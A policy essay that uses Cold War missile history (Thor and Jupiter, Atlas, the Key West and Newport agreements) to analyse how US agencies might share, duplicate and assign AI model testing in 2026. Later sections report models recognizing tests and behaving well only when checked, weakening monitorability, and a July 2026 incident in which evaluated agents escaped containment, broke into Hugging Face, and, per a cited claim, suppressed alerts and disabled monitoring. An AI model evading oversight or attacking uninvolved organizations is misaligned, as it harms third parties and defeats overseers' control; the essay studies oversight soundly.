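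There are several possible hosts for testing. NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. Horizon notes that the Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. On the civilian side, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

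Much AI testing doesn't need a shared site. AISI has published parts of its evaluation software, which other agencies can download, whereas missile tests needed a physical range such as White Sands. A shared facility for AI testing is mainly useful when the test, the model or both must stay secret.

Secrecy makes the arrangements harder. One option is for the developer to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto government computers. The host needs enough modern chips to run a frontier model, a building approved for classified work and staff with security clearances. It also becomes a target. The Congressional Research Service warns about concentrating sensitive details of models in federal systems, and a store of several companies' weights would attract attackers even more. The other option is to send the test to the developer's own data centre. The weights stay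 where they are, but the developer must have an area secure enough for the government's secrets, and its staff must not learn the questions.

A missile test usually destroyed the missile, but a copied model still works after its evaluation. Whoever hosts the copy would need a rule about deleting it, particularly if the host might also want to use the model. The executive order requires suitable terms on the "use" of models that developers share. Those terms could bar agencies from using test copies in operations, depending on the framework, which is unpublished.

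The agencies also protect their secrets under different rules. Permission to see nuclear weapon designs doesn't include permission to see signals intelligence, or the reverse. A shared facility would need to keep the two separate and give regulators without clearances a summary they could use. NSPM-11 orders joint exchanges of data and models that work across several secure networks, but these are for national security missions and would not obviously help the CPSC or a bank supervisor.

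Scheduling would be tighter than it was on the missile ranges. A missile program could wait for a free launch date, but under the order the agencies have at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. If the host ran its own tests first, a guest might get only the last few days. The agencies would need to agree on a testing schedule before a model arrived.

They would also need to settle who pays. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", and that cheap tests can understate what a model can do. Under the 1950 rule, the host would fund the ordinary computing and an agency with unusual requirements would buy the extra equipment. Charging users can discourage waste. Wolf describes how the military began charging its own units for air transport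 in 1958, partly so that they would think harder about what they needed to send. But an agency with a small budget might skip an expensive AI test even if the risk was serious. A common fund for a basic set of tests would reduce that danger, though the agencies would still have to agree on which tests to include.

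## Duplicate programs and duplicate testing

If several agencies rely on the same tests and those tests miss a dangerous ability, they all miss it. A second tester might catch the error, but the government would pay for much of the work twice. The Defense Department faced a similar choice in 1955 and decided to develop two intermediate-range missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter.

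### Why the government approved two missiles

In early 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. The panel gave priority to the ICBM but also recommended a shorter-range missile, which engineers could probably finish sooner. Wilson was unenthusiastic and, according to Deveraux, complained that a big rocket cost at least twice as much as a plane and worked only once.

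The department considered five plans for an IRBM, none of which gave the Army the main role. But the Army had an experienced team at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama under Wernher von Braun, who had led Germany's V-2 program. The Air Force suggested dividing the team among the services, and the Army refused. In November the department recommended two programs, Thor (IRBM No. 1) and Jupiter (IRBM No. 2). Jupiter was a joint Army and Navy project that would provide a missile for ships and a land-based alternative to Thor.

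Eisenhower approved the plan in December "with some qualms". He suspected that the services had spent the autumn arguing over who would be in charge, but Wilson assured him that two programs would bring the benefits of competition without interfering with each other. Max Rosenberg, an Air Force historian whom Deveraux quotes, called the plan a compromise that did not completely satisfy any service. The second missile was therefore partly a backup in case Thor failed and partly a way to settle the dispute between the services.

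The Navy withdrew from Jupiter in late 1956 to build Polaris, a smaller missile with solid fuel. It disliked Jupiter's liquid fuel, which was awkward and dangerous to store on board, and it needed a missile that could lift off quickly enough to avoid hitting the ship, with guidance that worked while the ship manoeuvred. Polaris went to sea on submarines in 1960 and stayed in American service for about two decades. Jupiter's only remaining role was as an alternative to Thor, and under Wilson's 1956 ruling the Air Force would operate it.

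### How Thor and Jupiter performed

Thor's first four launches, between January and August 1957, all failed. That May, Jupiter became the first Western IRBM to fly successfully, according to *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*.

Differences in ground testing may explain part of the gap. The evidence comes from *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Army held each Jupiter down on a stand and fired its engine before flight. The Air Force had adopted what it called a "maximum risk" plan, which accepted more failures in exchange for earlier demonstrations. It then moved the flights up by seven months, while the test stands were ten months late, partly because the Air Force and its contractor were arguing over who would pay for about $250,000 of fixed equipment.

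As a result, the Air Force launched or tried to launch 14 Thors before it completed a full-duration ground firing of a whole missile in May 1958. Four exploded on the launch stand, one broke up in flight, and safety officers destroyed two. The other seven met their objectives to varying degrees. GAO thought earlier ground tests would probably have reduced the losses, but it could not attribute the losses directly to the lack of tests. The Air Force had also denied GAO many of the relevant records.

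The Army rated 22 of Jupiter's 29 development flights as successes and only 2 as failures. Jupiter clearly had a better start than Thor, though comparing these figures with those for the first 14 Thors isn't fair, since the Army was judging its own missile over a longer period.

In August 1957 Wilson appointed a committee to choose between the missiles or combine them. It was still deadlocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. The government then ordered both missiles into production, with four squadrons planned for each. Air Force leaders protested that this was wasteful, Neufeld reports, although they asked for about twice as many IRBMs in total, all of them Thors. Neil McElroy, Wilson's successor, refused, largely for political reasons.

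### Jupiter under the Air Force

The Air Force, which was now paying for Jupiter, took over management of the program, while Army engineers continued the technical work. During 1958 the Air Force reduced the planned force from four squadrons to three and dropped the requirement that the missile be mobile. The Army had designed Jupiter to travel by road so that it would be more likely to survive a surprise attack. Without mobility, Jupiter largely duplicated Thor.

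Starting in October 1959, the Army transferred von Braun's team to NASA, the new civilian space agency, and gave the land-based ballistic missile mission to the Air Force. A U.S. Army article credits this to Lieutenant General Arthur Trudeau, the Army's research chief, who had concluded that the Army needed only fairly short-range missiles.

Thor was deployed first, in Britain, starting in September 1958. Under the plan, the Royal Air Force would operate four squadrons of 15 missiles each while the US Air Force kept control of the warheads. Jupiter took longer, partly because the United States failed to reach an agreement with France. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*, two squadrons were operational in Italy by 1961 and one in Turkey in 1962. The government had retired both missiles by the end of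 1963.

The Air Force planned to reuse its Thors, but not its Jupiters, to launch spacecraft. In congressional testimony reproduced in *Operation Pot Pie* (1963), General Gerrity explained that the Air Force had more experience with Thor as a space booster, so using it would cost less. Representative Flood complained that 45 Jupiters were going on "the garbage heap".

The Army's missile work gave the country a second way to launch a satellite, although nobody had approved its Jupiter program for that purpose. The government had chosen a Navy rocket, Vanguard, to launch the first American satellite, but it exploded on 6 December 1957. An Army Jupiter-C put Explorer 1 into orbit instead, on 31 January 1958. Despite its name, the Jupiter-C was a modified Redstone, which the Army had used to test technology for Jupiter.

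### Waste or useful insurance?

Deveraux concludes that the duplication strained the defence budget and took money from conventional weapons. Missiles and nuclear weapons took up nearly half of the Army's research and development budget in 1957, while new vehicles received 4.5 percent. Missiles of all kinds took up about a fifth of the defence budget in 1955 and 1956, twice the share Wilson thought sustainable. These figures show how expensive missiles were, but they cover many projects besides the two IRBMs.

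The second IRBM was still expensive. The Army's missile agency originally estimated that the whole Jupiter program would cost about $452 million. By January 1958 the approved figure for that fiscal year alone was about $360 million, most of it for production. Thor's cost is harder to isolate because its engine, guidance and nose cone came from the Atlas ICBM, so the Air Force had already paid for some of its development. In late 1955 the Defense Department expected to spend $358 million on both IRBMs over the next two fiscal years.

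Michael Armacost's *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), a study of the Thor and Jupiter controversy, is more favourable to duplication. Armacost argues that parallel programs can be justified when a technical problem is urgent, because they speed up learning. The historian Gates Brown thinks the competition improved the American IRBM program. The Air Force used a similar argument for Titan, a second ICBM that it developed alongside Atlas. Trevor Gardner, the official who championed the Air Force's missiles, defended Titan as insurance against failure. According to a history from the Air & Space Forces Association, critics complained that Titan doubled the basic cost of the ballistic missile effort.

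A second program is useful insurance only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Great Missile Hoax*, a partisan attack on the Army, denied that Thor and Jupiter were truly competing approaches. It had a point, because Rocketdyne built the engines for both. Faults in the turbopumps, which feed propellants into the engines, affected Atlas, Thor and Jupiter, and GAO links them to eight failed flights. The Army stopped flying Jupiter in February 1958 until it had a fix, and had no more turbopump failures after it resumed in May. The Air Force kept flying, and GAO thought it could have avoided two of its later losses. Having two programs did not prevent the shared fault, but their different responses to it were informative.

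The case for developing both missiles seems fairly strong. By August 1957 Thor had failed in all four of its flights, and a government with no alternative would have had good reason to worry. A choice based on flights alone would probably have favoured Jupiter, yet Thor reached its overseas bases first and proved more useful afterwards, so it was hard to know early on which program to cancel. The case for producing both is weaker. Thor had flown successfully by early 1958, and a second type of missile required more factories, training and spare parts to do much the same job.

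### When overlap helps

Political scientists have studied the same question for government agencies in general. Martin Landau, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), challenged the assumption that overlap is simply waste. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, and Landau argued that governments can do the same with agencies. This works only if one part's failure doesn't disable the others, as a leak could disable two brakes that share a hydraulic line.

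Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), using cases from urban transit. Bendor showed that overlap can improve reliability even when agencies aren't completely independent. A second agency helps as long as it sometimes succeeds when the first fails, though it helps less the more often they fail together. Rivalry can also give officials a reason to work harder and politicians another source of information.

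But agencies can respond to overlap by doing less. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to put in. If two agencies both care about a result, each may free-ride by leaving the work to the other, and together they can do worse than one agency would have done alone. In the model, overlap is most useful when the agencies' goals differ from those of the politicians who oversee them, and less useful when at least one agency already wants what the politicians want.

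The services did little free-riding on Thor and Jupiter, because each wanted its own missile to win. Agencies that test AI models may have less incentive to test thoroughly. An agency gets little credit for confirming another agency's finding that a model is safe, and if both miss a danger, each can point out that the other missed it too.

### The arithmetic of two testers

A second tester might reduce the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each tester misses such a capability 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

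Now suppose some shared cause makes both testers miss the capability in 10 percent of cases, while each still misses 20 percent overall. Out of 100 dangerous models, both miss the 10 that the shared cause affects. Each tester also misses 10 of the remaining 90, or one in nine. If those other errors are independent, both testers miss about one of the 90 (one in 81). Both therefore miss about 11 of the 100 models. A third tester with the same weakness would reduce the number missed by all testers only to about 10.

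Testers can also raise false alarms. In one of Thor's early flights, a safety officer destroyed the missile after 35 seconds because of a faulty reading on the range's equipment. Suppose two AI testers each wrongly object to 10 percent of safe models, independently of each other. If either can block a release, 19 percent of safe models will be blocked, because both testers will approve only 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9).

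| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 10% |
| Two testers, either can block, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Two testers, either can block, some shared misses | 11% | 19% |
| Two testers, both must object, independent errors | 36% | 1% |

The value of a second tester depends partly on how many models are dangerous. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, adding an independent tester with the power to block catches about one more dangerous model and blocks about nine more safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but probably not if it is a minor fraud.

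Free-riding could remove the benefit of paying a second agency to test. If each agency relaxed because the other was also checking, and its miss rate rose from 20 to 45 percent, the two together would miss about 20 percent of dangerous capabilities, the same share that one careful agency would miss alone.

### Why AI testers may make the same mistakes

Some models can recognize tests, and this could mislead every tester at once if the models behave well only when they expect to be checked. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognizes a test can still behave as it normally would.

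Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. If two agencies both use simulations with these flaws, the model may behave well in both tests, and the matching results would be weak evidence of safety.

This problem affects tests of a model's tendencies more than tests of its abilities. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test, but one that fails might be unable to do it or might be holding back. Testers can therefore trust a success more than a failure, yet an agency would usually rely on a failure to call a model safe.

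Testers also share more ordinary weaknesses. They may depend on the same developer for access and technical help, or use the same evaluation software. The British institute develops its expertise partly with CAISSI, the renamed American centre, according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Cooperation helps both improve, but it can also spread mistaken assumptions between them.

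A second tester would be more useful if it used a different method from the first. One agency could run simulations while another examined records of how the model behaved during training or in real work inside the company. OpenAI already monitors its models in both settings. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. Using both methods is still probably safer than repeating one, because a model that recognizes a simulation may not recognize every ordinary task as a possible test.

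### Which AI tasks to duplicate

Tests for the most severe harms seem the best candidates for duplication. Examples are tests of whether a model can break into well-defended networks without help or give someone useful instructions for making a dangerous virus. Missing such an ability could be disastrous, and few models are capable enough to need the full tests. The agencies should design their tests separately and record their results before comparing them. This would keep some of their errors independent and make free-riding easier to detect.

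Having another team review the results takes far fewer resources than repeating the whole test. A second tester might never notice a mistake like the setup error in the Zero Energy test, but outside reviewers could look for it in the logs without a copy of the model.

Some duplication is also worthwhile when searching software for flaws. The executive order directs Treasury's clearinghouse to prevent duplicate scans, which makes sense if organizations use the same tool. But different AI models may find different flaws, and a false alarm here wastes a programmer's time without blocking anyone's product. The clearinghouse could allow overlapping searches and merge the reports before sending them to the software's maintainers.

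Decisions about thresholds and releases are poor candidates for duplication. If two agencies could each block a model, the developer would have to satisfy whichever was stricter, and more safe models would be held up. It would be better for one body to decide after seeing both agencies' results, and to order another test when the results conflict. With the illustrative numbers, the testers would disagree about 18 of every 100 safe models and both object to only one, so most false alarms would lead to more testing instead of an immediate refusal.

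The government also has little reason to duplicate an entire secure facility. A second facility would be expensive, and storing model weights there would give thieves another target. Several agencies can run different tests at one site, as the services did on the shared missile ranges, although one incident can then stop all the work there.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most evaluation activity only around the end of September, after tightening its internet access controls and adding live monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A similar pause in the United States could use up most or all of the 30 days agencies have with a new model. A standby agreement with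 another laboratory to run the most important tests would reduce that risk at much lower cost than a second full facility.

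## Assigned tasks that are neglected and risks that no agency owns

A backup tester adds little if the agency mainly responsible for a risk puts hardly any effort into it, and giving an agency exclusive responsibility does not guarantee effort. The Air Force fought the Army for years over long-range missiles but had no project to build an intercontinental ballistic missile for several of those years.

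### The missile the Air Force set aside

In 1946 the Army Air Forces hired the aircraft maker Convair to work on a ballistic missile called MX-774. It was supposed to carry a 5,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 miles and land within a mile of the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how Convair lightened the design of the German V-2, partly by using pressure in the fuel tanks to keep the missile rigid.

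The airmen cancelled the project in 1947, a year after the War Department made them responsible for developing guided missiles. Budget cuts forced them to choose between programs, and they kept Snark and other winged missiles. The Army had no clear right to take over the work, because the September 1947 agreement gave missiles for strategic targets to the Air Force. Convair continued with leftover government funds and its own money, and in 1948 it launched three test rockets, each of which failed after a brief flight.

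The Air Force continued some work on long-range rockets. According to Neufeld, it kept paying for Convair's guidance research and asked the research organization RAND to report when such rockets looked feasible. RAND did so in December 1950. Some officers dismissed its conclusions as "highly theoretical", but in January 1951, with extra money from the Korean War budget, the Air Force gave Convair a contract for a new study. The first six months cost $500,000. Most missile development money still went to winged designs such as Snark and Navaho.

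Convair now had to plan for an 8,000-pound warhead that would land within 1,500 feet of its target. It thought this was possible, but the missile might have to be 160 feet long and have five or six engines.

### What changed by 1954

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and scientists said a warhead weighing as little as 1,500 pounds could soon have the force of a million tons of TNT. The Air Force cut the planned warhead for the missile, now called Atlas, to 3,000 pounds. Atlas could then be about 75 feet long, with three engines. A bigger explosion also made accuracy less important, so the Air Force later accepted a miss of two or three miles.

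Trevor Gardner, who became the Air Force Secretary's special assistant for research and development in 1953, pushed hard to use this opportunity. He organized a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann to oversee the strategic missile programs, and he recruited Brigadier General Bernard Schriever to manage the ICBM. Neufeld writes that senior officers disliked taking orders from a young civilian and that Gardner was also abrasive.

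On 14 May 1954 General Thomas White gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority and put it under a special office on the west coast, which became Schriever's Western Development Division. Two years earlier, the Air Staff had called missiles "just another type of weapon" that its ordinary offices could handle. Officers in those offices also had to work on bombers and fighters, whereas the success of Schriever's staff depended on ballistic missiles.

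Neufeld mentions that a "superagency" might have taken over Atlas. The Air Force assumed it would keep the missile, but the possibility of losing it presumably gave its leaders another reason to make the program work.

Higher priority did not persuade General Curtis LeMay, who until 1957 ran Strategic Air Command, which would have to operate the missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013) reports that he consistently put ballistic missiles last among his command's funding priorities. He said that Atlas would become reliable only after long experience in the field, but he opposed the spending needed to deploy it. He wanted the money for missiles that would help his bombers get through enemy defences.

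### Did the technology justify the delay?

In *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, Gainor (2011) argues that the limited power of early atomic weapons and the difficulty of building long-range missiles contributed more to the delay than the Air Force's attachment to bombers, which many historians have blamed. He argues that critics have judged the period in hindsight, after the shock of Sputnik. In the late 1940s the government was busy preparing bombers to reach the Soviet Union and missiles to stop Soviet bombers.

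The dates support Gainor fairly well. The Air Force gave Atlas top priority about 18 months after the first hydrogen bomb test. Atlas first flew successfully in December 1957, less than four months after the first successful Soviet ICBM test. The Soviet missile weighed about 280 tons and was a poor weapon, and only a few entered service. By waiting for a lighter warhead, the United States arguably avoided building a similar missile.

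But heavy warheads don't fully explain why the Air Force preferred winged missiles, because those missiles had to carry them too. Its leaders thought winged missiles were a necessary step towards ballistic ones. They were partly right, because engineers later used rocket engine technology from Navaho, a winged missile, in the Atlas ballistic missile. Snark, the winged missile the Air Force favoured, was operational for only four months in 1961. *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, a thesis by Bair, an Air Force major, finds that the first push for the ICBM came from outside military channels. One possible reason he gives is that the missile would compete with bombers for missions and money.

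The state of technology seems a good reason not to have built an ICBM in the late 1940s, but it is a weaker reason to have had no project at all between 1947 and 1951. The later study cost little, and a similar one in 1948 could have kept a team together and identified what a usable missile would need. Instead, much of that work depended on Convair being willing to spend its own money.

### Close air support

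The Air Force also gave a low priority to close air support (attacks near friendly troops), which the government had assigned to it in 1947 and 1948. Wolf writes that the Air Force let its ability to attack ground targets decline while it favoured multi-role fighters and preparations for atomic warfare. The Army needed the support, but a 1951 agreement between the two services' secretaries barred it from duplicating the Air Force's work with aeroplanes or helicopters.

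The rule against duplication therefore made the neglect worse. The Army eventually got around the rule with its helicopters, and by the mid-1970s the Air Force was also providing more support, with new aircraft such as the A-10. The result was the overlap that the rule was meant to prevent. Congress then asked why both services were doing the job, and in September 1975 the services sent a joint letter explaining the differences.

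Soldiers notice quickly when aircraft don't come, so the Army had reason to keep complaining. Nobody was waiting for an ICBM in the same way. Preventing rare disasters is more like the ICBM case, because the people an agency fails to protect may not notice the failure until the disaster happens.

### Why agencies neglect some tasks

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that organizations develop a shared view of their central task, give less energy and money to other tasks, and may resist taking on new ones that seem incompatible with it. The Air Force's central task in the early 1950s was flying bombers. The Air Force could want to own missiles, which might otherwise strengthen the Army, without much wanting to build them.

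The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with several goals tends to neglect those that conflict with its main mission or are hard to measure. A forestry agency, for example, can count the timber it sells more easily than the harm to wildlife it prevents. Its staff may work hard and still protect wildlife badly.

A task may also be assigned to no agency. In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), Jacob Gersen pointed out that statutes can leave gaps between agencies as well as overlaps. A legislature may leave a gap because it wants nobody to regulate something or because it failed to foresee a problem.

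A risk that no agency owns has to be assigned to one, but if an agency already has jurisdiction and does little, restating its responsibility in a law or an order probably won't help much. The Air Force was already responsible for strategic missiles when it neglected them. Its Atlas missile advanced after the program received a high priority, money and an office with no competing task.

### The risks outside the 2026 order

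The June 2026 executive order focuses on hacking, which fits the existing work of its three main agencies, the NSA, CISA and Treasury. The government has decided much less about some other risks, as shown in the table, which is based on inferences from the June documents and the agencies' existing work.

| Risk | Who has a related task | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for hacking | NSA, CISA and Treasury | Authority to obtain a model from an unwilling developer |
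| Biological misuse | CAISSI, through voluntary agreements | A biological threshold in the executive order |
| Loss of control | CAISSI, which issues guidance on incidents in training and testing | An agency responsible for checking developers' controls |
| AI used inside its developer | NSA, which helps willing companies with security | A federal duty to report models or incidents |

Suppose a developer builds a model that is excellent at helping someone make a virus but mediocre at hacking. Under the order's text, the NSA Director would have no clear reason to designate it. The framework's reportedly broader wording might cover the model, but Biber's argument suggests that the NSA would still treat biology as a secondary job. No one has yet tested this prediction on the NSA.

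CAISSI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has the clearest mandate to test for biological risks, but it is in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it in November as tiny and without a permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

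The order also mainly covers the period before release, so it may miss a model that a developer uses only internally. In their policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. They suggest applying the voluntary framework as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

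Staffing often shows what the government values better than a list of assignments does, and other agencies besides CISA are short of people. Horizon wrote in June that the National Cyber Director's small office had recently lost some of its AI staff, and that little was public about which Treasury offices would do the new work or how many people they had. The order expands a federal program that hires technologists for limited terms, and NSPM-11 creates a reserve of outside AI experts. Horizon places specialists in government, so it has an interest in describing a shortage, but other evidence also suggests one. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported in October that CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project.

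Temporary experts can help an agency start a new job, but they may leave just as they have learned it. They are also less likely to change what the permanent staff regard as the agency's real work. The missile precedent is a reason to give biology or loss of control its own office, with a budget that its parent agency could not easily move to hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization entirely on their own. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

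They first tried to escape around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to people Reuters interviewed, the FBI was told about the breach before OpenAI noticed what its agent was doing.

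The FBI is responsible for investigating computer intrusions, so the break-in itself had an owner. No federal agency had a clear duty to find out why OpenAI's controls had failed or whether its next test would be safer. Several other bodies asked questions instead:

- The White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*.
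- The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing on 31 July, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).
- Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported in early August.
- Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September and asked for internal communications by 1 October.

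*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc" by early August. The inquiries overlapped because no single agency had the job of establishing the facts for all of them.

The fullest outside investigation came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports Hawley's complaint that the investigators had limited visibility into what led to the attack and what followed. METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas a government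 investigator with a subpoena could have demanded more.

### Which bodies had authority?

Congress can demand documents and testimony, but one subcommittee cannot order a company to change its testing. The main federal hacking law may not help prosecutors. They have to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorized access, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current law for such a charge.

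Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks the argument gets weaker with each incident. The first company might plausibly say it did not know its agents could do this, but companies can hardly say so after several similar cases. But knowing that a test might go wrong is different from intending the break-in, so a court might not accept Kajunju's reasoning in a criminal case.

Johnson's other experts suggested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which might already have jurisdiction because it acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. But supervising dangerous experiments differs from its usual work of protecting consumers and competition, so if James Q. Wilson is right, the FTC would probably be slow to take on the job.

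State AI laws probably did not fill the gap either. Covino and colleagues judge that the incident likely fell below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Even when a company has to report, these laws require little more than a summary.

### Why California sued

California used older and broader laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*), and he sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the suit's two main claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and that it deceived the public with its promises about safety.

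Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he described it as one of "80 known incidents". He also cited OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

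OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true. Whatever it decides, OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because a ruling would directly bind only OpenAI, while a regulator could set the same testing rules for every developer.

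The lawsuit shows that a state can act when no federal agency has a clear duty to do so. But it came four months after the break-in, and the judge, who has no permanent technical staff, would have to decide what safe testing requires. If other states sued, OpenAI might face conflicting orders. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for federal safety standards and more rigorous agency tests of whether models can escape isolated environments, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

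Covino and colleagues want standard rules for what companies report about internal incidents, to whom and by when. Such rules would have helped little in the first week of this incident, because OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not where it came from. If one agency had received both Hugging Face's report and a list of the hacking tests that developers were running that week, it could have called OpenAI several days earlier.

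## Who settles disputes, and with what authority

Even if one agency collected those reports, someone would still have to settle disagreements about how the government should respond. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the FBI might have wanted OpenAI to leave its systems untouched as evidence, while CISA wanted it to close the security hole immediately. The Secretary of Defense eventually settled such disagreements over missiles, but the first Secretary had much less authority than the job required.

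### Coordination and the Newport conference

The Key West paper often requires a service to act "in coordination with" the others. Its glossary, which Wolf reprints, defines this as a procedure in which the other services take an active part and the service in charge seeks their agreement. If they don't agree, the dispute goes to the next higher authority "in which all participants have a voice". An objecting service therefore couldn't block a plan just by withholding its agreement, but it could force a more senior authority to consider the plan.

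Most disputes went next to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This was a weakness because the Chiefs headed the services that were already disagreeing. If they split along the same lines, the question went to the Secretary of Defense.

The paper also states that new technology, among other things, might make different assignments desirable, and it makes the Secretary responsible for deciding this and acting on it. On 24 May 1949 Secretary Johnson moved one minor task, the operation of controlled minefields, from the Army to the Navy by adding a few words to the Navy's list of functions. The next day he asked the Chiefs how to divide guided missiles, and they took almost six months to answer that they couldn't divide the whole field. The minefields were presumably easier to reassign because neither service expected its future budget to depend on them.

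Forrestal learned how little a signed agreement could settle when the Navy and the Air Force were arguing again within days of the Key West agreement's publication in April 1948. The Air Force had asked to take charge of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which handled and assembled atomic weapons, and the Navy feared losing access to them. Forrestal consulted two retired officers, General Spaatz of the Air Force and Admiral John Towers of the Navy. Both called the agreement satisfactory, as long as a service with primary responsibility for a task didn't shut the others out of it. But each then recommended that his own service control the atomic weapons.

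From 20 to 22 August, Forrestal met the Chiefs at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where they agreed on a supplement to the Key West paper. It gave each service exclusive responsibility for planning its primary task, but this did not "imply preclusive participation", so other services could also take part. The responsible service decided what forces the task required, counting what the others could contribute. The Air Force would thus plan strategic bombing but had to include the Navy's carriers in its calculations.

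The conferees admitted that the agreement's results would depend on the spirit in which the services carried it out. They arranged to explain it to the senior staffs two days later and hoped newspapers would not report it as a victory for anyone. According to *The Defense Environment of the 1950s*, a chapter of an official Army history, Forrestal thought he had negotiated a truce at Key West and again at Newport, but both times he found that each service interpreted the agreement to suit itself.

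The Newport conference also led to the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which was meant to give the Chiefs technical assessments that didn't come from a service promoting its own weapon. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who chaired the military's Research and Development Board, had proposed the group, and Forrestal had to persuade the Chiefs, who were lukewarm. A similar group could help when the NSA and CAISI disagree about how dangerous a model is, since whoever settles the dispute would otherwise have to rely on the two agencies' own tests.

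### How the Secretary gained more power

Forrestal was partly responsible for his own difficulties. As Secretary of the Navy, he had helped persuade Congress to give the new Secretary of Defense little authority and a small staff. The 1947 act gave him only "general" direction over the three services, which remained executive departments. Their secretaries sat on the National Security Council, could go directly to the President, and kept any power that the act didn't expressly give to Forrestal. By the end of 1948, he was asking for changes to the law.

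Congress amended the National Security Act in August 1949, after Forrestal had left office. The amendments made the services parts of a single Department of Defense and removed the word "general" from the law's description of the Secretary of Defense's authority. The service secretaries lost their seats on the National Security Council and their direct access to the President. But the Secretary of Defense still couldn't transfer the combat functions that the law gave to each service, and he had to report to Congress before making a substantial change to other functions set by law. A service secretary or a member of the Joint Chiefs could also take a complaint to Congress after informing the Secretary of Defense.

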